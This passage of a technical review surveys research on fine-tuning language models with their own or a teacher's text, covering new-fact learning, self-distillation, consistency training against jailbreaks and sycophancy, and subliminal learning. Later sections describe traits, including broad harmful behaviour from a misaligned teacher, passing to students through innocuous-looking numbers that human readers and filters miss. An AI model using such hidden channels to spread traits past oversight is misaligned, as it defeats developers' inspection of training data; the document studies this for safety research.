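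The change in the student's accuracy varied much more. On the logic puzzles, accuracy started at 42.4% and rose by as much as 49.5 points. On hard mathematics, eight of the nine versions showed no clear change, and the ninth, whose teacher was given the larger model's worked solutions, lost 7.7 points.

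## Learning facts and skills the model does not have

Most of the experiments so far taught models things they could already partly do, so training mainly had to make good answers more common. This does not work when a good answer depends on facts the model has not learned, such as last month's news or an obscure person's birthplace.

### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar knowledge

A token can be improbable because the writer chose a word the model would not have chosen, or because it states something the model doesn't know. Perplexity doesn't separate these two causes. Suppose a 20-token answer has 17 tokens of ordinary phrasing, each with a probability of 0.3, and a name made up of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.001. The total negative log-probability is 41.2, about half of it from the name, and the perplexity is 7.8. If the model rephrases the answer and the probability of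 each phrasing token rises to 0.8, the perplexity falls to 3.4. The name still contributes 20.7 to the total negative log-probability, because rewording doesn't make a fact easier to guess from the question.

Rewriting therefore removes only the surprise that comes from style. Masking improbable tokens also removes the surprise that comes from missing knowledge, while selective language modelling is designed to keep the tokens that contain knowledge the model lacks.

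### Known and unknown facts

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar knowledge, an experiment has to keep the wording constant. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) came close in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by using short questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?", answered with just a name.

They first sorted the questions by what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already answer. The model answered each question 170 times: for each of ten prompts with different worked examples, it gave one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5.

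| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, at temperature 0 | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, at temperature 0 | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only at temperature 0.5 | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Accuracy on other questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it reproduced every training answer, so it could learn the unknown facts, but much more slowly than the known ones. The comparison is not quite fair, since the model could often answer the known examples already and had little to learn from them beyond the format.

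Learning the unknown facts made the model worse at answering other questions. Gekhman and colleagues used this loss as a measure of hallucination, because the model has to answer those questions from what it learned before fine-tuning. A simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² of 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

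Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned a training set of only unknown facts should score about 29%. The same pattern appeared, at less than half the strength, on types of questions absent from the training set.

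After training on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early avoids this drop, but mostly because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered fewer questions, but its accuracy on those it answered was 61.8% at both points.

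### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% within one or two passes over the training data. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, but stayed stable when the training set had none. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages old knowledge, while the model learns the new knowledge more slowly.

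The 2024 paper suggested that the model picks up a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for a different cause by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million of them, its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 points when they were codes.

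The training answers were country names in both cases, so they were probably about equally surprising, and yet the damage differed by a factor of about ten. The surprise of the target therefore can't explain all the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that stores each place under an internal vector k. One small training step on a new place j then changes the score of answer y for an old place h by

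$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, u_y the vector that the model uses to score answer y, a_j the new place's country, and ū_j the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, while a random code has little overlap with Milan. This doesn't rule out the habit explanation, because a model may also learn to treat questions about codes as a separate kind of task.

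A KL penalty greatly reduced the damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on all the facts with an extra loss for moving away from the copy's predictions. The model learned the new facts about as fast as it did without the penalty, ending less than 1.5 points behind, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only 2 points. In training on 15,000 general instruction examples, the penalty cut the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. All the training answers were the original ones, so the protection didn't depend on model-written text.

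### Soft targets on the human answer

On-policy SDFT combines a teacher that sees the answer with text that the student writes. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the teacher and dropped the student's text. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation, both copies read the human-written answer y* token by token and predict what comes next. The teacher's prompt also contains the whole answer and an instruction to repeat it. The loss is the forward KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over the T tokens of the answer:

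$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the human's token a target of 1 and every other token a target of 0. The teacher's targets spread the probability over several tokens where the wording is a matter of choice. Where the person wrote "weight", for example, the teacher may also give some probability to "mass". At the positions where the teacher was least sure, it gave the human's token an average probability of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for a student trained on the teacher's targets and 0.94 for one trained with SFT.

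Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on tool use, chemistry, physics with materials science, and biology. The models could already do part of each task. The table shows average accuracy across the four tasks.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | On-policy SDFT | Gold-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 46.57 | 68.91 | 66.38 | 70.66 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 53.86 | 71.86 | 63.51 | 73.56 |
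| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.03 | 70.49 | 41.44 | 71.11 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 58.51 | 71.15 | 68.98 | 72.59 |

The new method came first on average for every model, but led SFT by less than two points. On tool use, it led SFT by about six points for two Qwen models over five repeated runs, but by only one point for Llama. It reduced general abilities about as much as SFT did, or slightly less.

The on-policy score of 66.38 for Qwen2.5 looks like an error, since the paper's four task scores for that model average 63.70. Llama ended on-policy training below its starting score, which looks more like failed training than slow learning. On-policy SDFT had also trailed SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model.

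### News the models had never seen

To study how models learn new facts, Zhu and colleagues used LiveNews, a set of 400 questions about news from after the models' training. They trained the models on paraphrased questions and answers and tested them with the original wording, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one phrasing.

| Model (% correct) | Untrained | SFT | On-policy SDFT | Gold-conditioned |
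|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 1.50 | 36.75 | 10.25 | 38.00 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 1.00 | 35.50 | 7.75 | 38.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.25 | 48.25 | 5.75 | 45.75 |

SFT and gold-conditioned distillation performed about equally, differing by 5 to 13 questions out of 400. Soft targets therefore gave no clear advantage when the knowledge was new. They also did little to protect Qwen2.5's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which fell from 58.63 to 36.78 after SFT and to 36.54 after gold-conditioned distillation. On-policy SDFT preserved more of the score, but the model hardly learned anything.

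According to Zhu and colleagues, on-policy SDFT lags because a student with no knowledge of the subject mostly writes wrong answers, so the teacher mostly scores poor text. The problem is probably worst for names of several tokens. If the right answer is "Hubbard County" and the student writes "Louisiana", the teacher can raise the probability of the token that begins "Hubbard". After that it is scoring continuations of "Louisiana", so the student gets no practice on the rest of the right name. Zhu and colleagues tried five or six learning rates for each model, and on-policy SDFT never caught up.

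Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model didn't help either, and with a weight of 0.3 or more, accuracy was well below that of SFT. Kaplan and colleagues used a weight of 1 and lost almost no accuracy. Their frozen copy had already been trained for one pass on known facts, so it gave answers in the right format, and the penalty may therefore have opposed fewer of the changes made in training.

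### Conflicting results on new facts

Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, taught a model about the natural disasters of 2025 better with on-policy SDFT than with SFT. The two groups set up their tests quite differently.

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| New material | 9 articles, about 100 questions on each | 400 news questions |
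| Teacher's prompt | Article and answer | Answer only |
| Passes through the data | Typically 4 | 4 |
| SFT | 80% | 36–48% |
| On-policy SDFT | 89% | 6–10% |

The teacher's prompt probably matters most. A teacher with the whole article in its prompt can correct almost anything the student writes about an earthquake, including details the question didn't ask for, while a teacher with only a short answer can correct only that answer. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, a teacher with the answer but no article did even worse than one with the article but no answer. A hundred questions on each event also cover the same facts in several ways. Even with SFT, the disaster questions were much easier to learn than the news, so they were easier material for both methods.

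The direction of the KL divergence can't explain on-policy SDFT's failure, because Zhu and colleagues ran it with forward KL. The direction did matter in gold-conditioned distillation, where switching to reverse KL lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on LiveNews from 38% to 11%.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used invented arithmetic to separate facts from skills. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model couldn't work out an entry from the others. The skill was combining lookups. The students began with 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, but they couldn't solve branching problems, which require holding one result while computing another. Some teachers knew five more tables, and others could solve branching problems. The teachers had learned this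 extra material in training rather than from a prompt.

Students trained with reverse KL on text they had written themselves reached 79.10% on branching structures that neither they nor their teachers had trained on, compared with 0.72% when the teacher had nothing new to teach. They reached only 13.12% on the new tables, and 0.54% when every step of a chain needed a new table. Training with forward KL restored much of the students' ability to learn facts, whether the student or the teacher had written the text. Text written by the student mainly helped with carrying out several steps in order.

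This seems to contradict the LiveNews result, where forward KL on the student's text taught almost nothing. Mistakes do less harm with digit tables than with names, though. After a wrong lookup, the next step still requires an entry from some table, and the teacher can still supply the right digit, whereas after wrong text about a news event, the teacher usually has no similar opportunity to supply the right fact.

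More samples can also help. *MixSD* (2026) taught Qwen3 models facts about an invented world, and its on-policy comparison, which drew eight answers per question instead of one, reached 99 to 100% on the training questions. But Qwen3 1.7B's average over five general tests fell from 56.5 to 5.1, lower than the 14.3 it scored after SFT.

The paper's method has the starting model write the training text before training. A copy that has seen the answer writes each token with probability 1 − λ; otherwise, a copy that hasn't seen it does. The student then trains on the mixed text in the ordinary way. The mixed text still favors the right answer as long as the uninformed copy has no strong wrong guess. If the informed copy always gives the right token, that token stays the most likely choice while the uninformed copy's best wrong guess has a probability below (1 − λ)/λ. This always holds at λ =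 0.5, but at 0.7 the limit is 0.43. Recall in Qwen3 8B was 97% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.7, which is consistent with this limit.

| Qwen3 8B on invented facts | Recall of trained facts | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 72.2 |
| SFT | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy, eight samples | 99 | 61.8 |
| Text from the informed copy only (λ = 0) | 100 | 66.7 |
| Mixed text, λ = 0.5 | 97 | 72.4 |

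Putting new facts into this model's own wording prevented most of the forgetting without slowing recall much. The method failed in the 1.7B model, where training only on the informed copy's text left a general average of 8.6. The recall test reused the training questions, so it was easier than LiveNews.

### Models that write their own study notes

The new material is often a document with no questions attached. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B a short encyclopaedia passage, had it list the passage's implications, and fine-tuned it on both the passage and the list. The model then answered questions without the passage in the prompt.

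Their method, SEAL, also trains the model to write better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set and tests it. SEAL then trains the model to produce the set that worked best. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages.

| Training text (% correct) | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
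|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, and notes clearly helped. The notes' main advantage doesn't seem to be that the model wrote them. GPT-4.1's notes gave accuracy 6.6 points higher than the untrained model's notes for single passages, but 1.6 points lower for 200 passages together. The instruction for writing the notes mattered more than which model wrote them. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.4%, higher than SEAL reached with the list. Asking for a longer list gave 49.3%. Adding SEAL training to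 the rewriting instruction raised accuracy to 55.6%.

The notes probably work because they state each fact several times in different forms, which gives the model more ways to recall it when asked a question. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that adding the original passage to the training text was a design choice. Zweiger and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show how well the notes would work without the passage.

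Training on notes doesn't prevent forgetting either. When the model learned passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Each round of SEAL training also took about six hours on two GPUs, because it required fine-tuning 750 copies of the model to find out which notes worked.

### Which part of "faster" holds for new content

None of these experiments shows that a model learns unknown facts in fewer training steps from text in its own words. Even in the plainest wording, unknown facts took many more passes than known ones. Higher final accuracy is possible, but it seems to depend less on who wrote the training text than on whether the teacher had a whole article to draw on or the text restated the same fact several times.

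Reduced forgetting is the benefit that carries over best to new facts, although it largely failed to appear on LiveNews. A KL penalty can provide this benefit without changing the human answers. When a new skill combines things the model already knows, however, the model's own attempts are partly right, and training on them works much as it does for familiar tasks.

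## Whether a model's own text is a stronger channel for changing its behaviour

Developers also fine-tune models to change how they behave, such as how they refuse dangerous requests or whether they agree with a user who is wrong. Text from the target model, or from a copy of it, could be a stronger channel for such changes than other text in three ways. The model might learn from it in fewer training steps and with less damage to other abilities. It might change the model's behaviour more. It might also carry traits that a person reading the text would not notice. All three concern training, which changes the weights, and not how a model responds to its own text in a prompt.

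### What a copy's text leaves to learn

Training a model on its own unaltered samples pushes its weights in no direction on average. Text from a copy of the model therefore teaches it something only if someone selects among the samples or the copy wrote under different conditions. A common difference is the system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation.

Suppose a copy writes with an extra prompt c in view, and the target model p then trains on the text without c. At each position, training pushes the score of a token w by p(w | x, c) − p(w | x) on average, where x is the question and the text so far. That difference is the effect of the prompt and nothing else. If a different model p′ writes under the same prompt, the push has two parts:

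$$p'(w \mid x,c) - p(w \mid x) = \big[p'(w \mid x,c) - p'(w \mid x)\big] + \big[p'(w \mid x) - p(w \mid x)\big]$$

When a target model is fine-tuned on text that another model wrote under a prompt, it has to learn both the prompt's effect on the other model and the ordinary differences between the two models, including their habits of wording. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of some word from 0.10 to 0.12 in the target model and from 0.25 to 0.27 in the other one. Training on text from a prompted copy of the target model then pushes the word's score up by 0.02. Training on text from the other model pushes it up by 0.17, and only 0.02 of that comes from the prompt.

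The same reasoning applies to human text, where the second part is usually even larger. If a model complies with a disguised harmful request two times in three, it already refuses one time in three, so learning to refuse in its own words involves a surprise of only ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. A 50-token human-written refusal with a perplexity of 4, compared with 1.5 for the model's own, adds about 49 nats unrelated to refusing.

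Text from a copy of the model is a cleaner but smaller signal. This supports the idea of low resistance, at least in theory, but doesn't settle whether such text can change the model's behaviour more than other text can.

### Consistency training

Consistency training relies on this clean signal. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain question, then altered the question with an addition that should make no difference, such as a jailbreak or a user's remark that they like a wrong answer. They trained the model for one pass to give its original answer to the altered question. The model wrote the target text itself, but under a different prompt from the one it sees in training.

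The jailbreak training sets contained only 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. On one test, training cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. In the experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), general knowledge scores did not fall, and rose by about two standard errors in two 27-billion-parameter models.

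Training on about a thousand of the model's own answers can thus change one behaviour a great deal. But the researchers kept only the harmful requests that the model already refused when asked plainly, so training extended an existing behaviour to new situations rather than creating one. They note that the same method could make a model consistently unsafe if its answers to plain requests were unsafe.

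Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on older models' answers. In the sycophancy experiments, these answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every model did worse than when trained on its own answers, except that the smallest was equally sycophantic either way. In the jailbreak experiments, the answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. On one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more harmless requests after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses than after training on its own.

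The two outcomes are compatible if the main problem with the GPT-3.5 answers was their quality. A previous Gemini model is nearly as capable as its successor and probably writes in a similar way, so its answers would differ little from the newer model's own. The study didn't measure perplexity or include human answers, so it can't show how much authorship matters by itself.

### No matched comparison

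Character training raises the same question. A developer fine-tunes an assistant to have stable traits, such as curiosity or candour, and the model can write the training text itself, under an instruction that describes the trait. The instruction plays the part of c. If such training works well, this could be because the model wrote the text, because the text is predictable to it, or because the developer could easily produce a lot of varied text.

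To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach the same behavioural change with the model's own text, with another model's text of equal perplexity, and with human text. No published experiment seems to have done this for character training or consistency training.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories when those characters resemble the assistants. One of its tests counted how often GPT-4.1 brought up otters or octopuses in conversations about things like planning a barbecue. This is only loosely relevant here, because a character can act like an assistant in a story that isn't especially predictable to the model.

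### Traits in lists of numbers

Experiments on hidden traits have compared copies with other models more directly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and their main experiment has since become a standard set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the teacher is an ordinary chat model whose system prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher continues short lists of three-digit numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.

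A student, which is the same model without the prompt, then trains on 10,000 of these lists. After training, the researchers ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. In one run where the animal was a wolf, Qwen2.5 7B named it in 50.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% before training. A person checking the training text would find only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in computer code and written-out reasoning. According to later papers, they found that a teacher with harmful tendencies passed those on too, and that the effect mostly failed when teacher and student started from different weights. Shuffling the numbers among the teacher's replies greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a few particular numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) explains these failures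 by treating the teacher as something like a random network. In this account, the trait changes the numbers in an arbitrary way, and only a student with almost the same internal structure can recover the trait from that change.

### Why imitation moves a copy towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the shared weights are θ₀, and the teacher takes one small step of size ε that lowers its loss L_T on some trait:

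$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

This step also shifts the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. On an input z, the shift is about εJΔ_T, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now takes one step of size η to match the teacher's outputs on z. With a squared-error loss, its weights move by

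$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top} J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever z is. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the teacher's trait changes by −Δ_T · Δ_S, so it falls or stays the same.

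A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Let its trait output be 2a + b and an unrelated output be a + 3b. The teacher raises the trait output by moving its weights by (0.2, 0.1), which also raises the unrelated output by 0.5. The student has the same starting weights and is trained only on the unrelated output. With a step size of 0.1, its weights move by (0.05, 0.15), which raises its trait output by 0.25 without any training on the trait. If the unrelated output were a − 3b, the teacher's change would lower it by 0.1, and imitation would still raise the student's trait output, by 0.01. In a model with other starting weights, a and b would affect the outputs differently. If its trait output were 2a − b, the student's step of (0.05, 0.15) would lower it by 0.05.

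The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full outputs. It also assumes that the teacher acquired the trait through training, but in the number experiment the trait came from a prompt.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts over many steps. Their small image network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

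The student's training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive in 78% of steps and accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

They also tried a KL penalty that held the student near its starting outputs early in training and then faded, but accuracy still reached 49%. A similar penalty, kept in place throughout training, had greatly reduced the damage from learning new facts. The fading penalty mostly delayed the change, at least in this very small network.

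### How the prompt enters the weights

In the number experiment, the teacher's weights never change, so the theorem doesn't directly explain how the trait gets from the prompt into the student's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They averaged the change the prompt causes in the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to get a single vector. Adding this vector to the model has much the same effect as the prompt.

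They then compared the student's activations before and after training on the numbers. The average change pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, students acquired the trait. Undoing the learned change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

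The explanation also predicts which traits won't transfer to students. For four of the 16 animals tested, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those traits from numbers either.

A vector can have some effects that many models share, such as more talk of cats, and others that are specific to one model, such as a small shift in which numbers it writes. Student models learn from the model-specific effects and then show the shared ones too. Adding a model's own vector helped it predict numbers it had written under the prompt, but adding OLMo's vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

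### Adapters, learning rates and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA correction is the number of independent directions it can use. In their tests, the trait transferred best at middle ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and weakly at very low and very high ranks. It did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

The trait also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf in 97.9% of replies when tested with the same prompt and in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. For a student trained with the default prompt, applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect. A trait that appears only under the training prompt is a much weaker change in the model than the first reports suggested.

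The claim about LoRA held up less well. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) showed that much of the pattern came from using one learning rate for all ranks. With a separate rate for each rank, low ranks transmitted the trait with 10,000 examples, while higher ranks needed more data. With 250,000 examples, every rank transmitted it, and training all the weights came close to doing so as the data grew to a million examples. The effect also appeared in a very small model after full fine-tuning with the simplest optimiser, so it requires neither LoRA nor the more elaborate optimisers that Blank and colleagues thought necessary.

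The amount of data is a more lasting limit. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones, so the student needs more distinct examples, not just more training steps. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of independently written examples. Consistency training needed only about a thousand, although it used other models and a behaviour that was visible in the text. The text therefore seems to be a weak channel for hidden traits, with each example adding very little.

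In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that a teacher model passes on its bias much more reliably when it is steered with a vector than when it is given a prompt. This included biases towards particular multi-word phrases.

Model-written text isn't essential either. Feng reproduced an earlier method that leaves existing pairs of better and worse answers unchanged and uses a model's probabilities to select the pairs that a trait prompt would affect most. A student trained on the selected pairs acquired the trait. The signal comes from the choice of texts, and people may have written all of them.

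### Students that are not copies

Cloud and colleagues' failures to transfer traits between different models suggested that the teacher and student might need a shared starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose developers had varied the initial random weights, the training text or the order of that text. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers with an animal preference and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

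| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, other data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, other initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo 1B, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, other training text | 37% | 2.1 |
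| OLMo, other initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair produced far more successful students than expected by chance, so no shared property is necessary, but the effect is much larger between copies. The table includes gains only for students that beat the controls, so the typical gain between different models is smaller than it appears from the table. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had also damaged the student's command of language.

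"Starting weights" can mean either the initial random weights or the weights at the moment when the teacher begins to differ from the student. The theorem concerns the second, which only copies of the same model share. Models with the same initial random weights have different weights by the end of their original training if they read the text in a different order. This may be why sharing the initial weights alone brought only a modest benefit in Pythia and no clear one in OLMo.

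Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between copies of Pythia, but only 5 to 36% between copies of OLMo. For some small models, much of the hidden signal is therefore a preference for certain numbers, which a statistical check could detect. Larger chat models lost most of the effect when Cloud's team shuffled the numbers, so their signal is probably harder to find.

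Teachers made from the student's own base model lost their advantage when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. The trait passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher from a different model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model. But a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability everywhere, and the student learns from this even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues dropped animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer from Pythia 160M to a larger Pythia almost vanished, while a little remained between copies of the same model.

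### Neighbouring traits

Researchers usually test whether the student acquires the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instead gave teachers 30 different colours, animals or cities to favour and measured how the probability of every possible answer changed in every student. A teacher that favoured emerald raised its student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald".

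In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 508 of those cases that answer came from the same group as the trait, such as another shade of red. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured vermilion, a student's log-probability for "red" was 10.89 nats higher than a control student's, while its log-probability for "vermilion" was only 0.16 nats higher. The same grouping appeared in five open models from four families, and when the training data was code, chemical symbols or arithmetic solutions instead of numbers.

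This extends the original finding, because testing only for the teacher's trait will miss many of the changes. In Llama 3.1, the result depended on the measure. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they counted replies, whereas Zhao and Zhong found the grouped pattern when they compared probabilities. The grouped pattern also makes the channel look less precise, since a list of numbers seems to carry a general direction more reliably than a specific preference. All the students in these tests were copies of their teachers.

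### When the student writes every word

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious trait than a favourite animal. They fine-tuned a teacher on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and it then gave harmful answers more widely. The student started from the same well-behaved model and trained only on harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of its replies in later tests that were harmful but coherent, averaged over four teachers. Llama 3.1 8B began at 6.7%, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

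| Training | General requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Student's answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Teacher's answers, student matches all its probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

In the middle row, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher only scored the tokens the student had chosen. The student still took on most of the teacher's behaviour. In a further test on Qwen3 14B, another model removed harmful answers before each update, discarding 15 to 20% of the student's text. This filtering did not reduce the transfer, so training was not merely reinforcing harmful answers the student already gave occasionally.

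The study also varied who wrote the text while keeping the teacher the same. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own solutions to mathematics problems, its harmful rate reached 28.0%. Matching them on the dataset's reference solutions raised the rate to 21.8%, about 70% of the increase seen with the teacher's solutions. The text's author therefore mattered less than the model that supplied the targets. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of authors, but it used only one model, and its targets came from a teacher, not the text.

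Askin and colleagues also ran the process in reverse. An unharmed teacher brought harmful students back close to the original level with all three methods, whereas harmful teachers never fully passed on their behaviour. The researchers suggest that the models' long safety training makes the reversal easier. If so, a model changes more readily towards behaviour it already has.

### Two readings

On one reading, text from copies of a model is unusually effective at changing its behaviour. The text differs from the model's own output mainly because of the copy's prompt, so training doesn't also have to adjust for differences in style. The text can also transmit a trait that human readers and automatic filters don't detect. The effect is several times larger when the teacher and student share the same weights.

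On the other reading, text like the model's own mostly preserves existing behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that models forget less when they train on text they have just written, and conclude from this that on-policy data is safer to learn from than "content on the internet or experience from other agents". The better safety scores after training on self-rewritten answers also support this reading.

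"Safer" has a limited meaning in that conclusion. Chen and colleagues measured whether models lost abilities, including the ability to refuse harmful requests, after training that rewarded correct answers. They did not test whether a model could acquire a new trait from text written under an unusual prompt or scored by a harmful teacher. In the experiments of Askin and colleagues, a model trained on fully on-policy text still became much more harmful.

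Both readings agree that any change from training can only come from whatever made the text differ from the model's plain samples, whether that was a filter, a teacher's scores or a prompt that is missing in training. When a model writes text under a special prompt and is then trained on that text without the prompt, it learns the prompted behaviour. Developers do this on purpose in context distillation. Consistency training does it with an ordinary prompt as the source of good behaviour, and in the number experiment the model picks up a preference that nobody can see in the text. In each case the model keeps its other habits because the text otherwise resembles what it would have written anyway.

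Models given consistency training became much harder to jailbreak or mislead and kept their general knowledge. The method can only teach behaviour that some prompt already brings out, and large changes of style remain difficult to teach this way. Training on a model's own text therefore works well for extending an existing behaviour to new situations, but poorly for creating one the model has never shown.

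### Copies that train on each other's transcripts

Developers increasingly run many copies of one model, and the transcripts are an obvious source of training data. If all the copies work under the same instructions, and the next model trains with those instructions in its context, the transcripts are close to unfiltered samples from the model, so training on them should change its behaviour little on average. Training only on the successful transcripts would strengthen whatever made them succeed.

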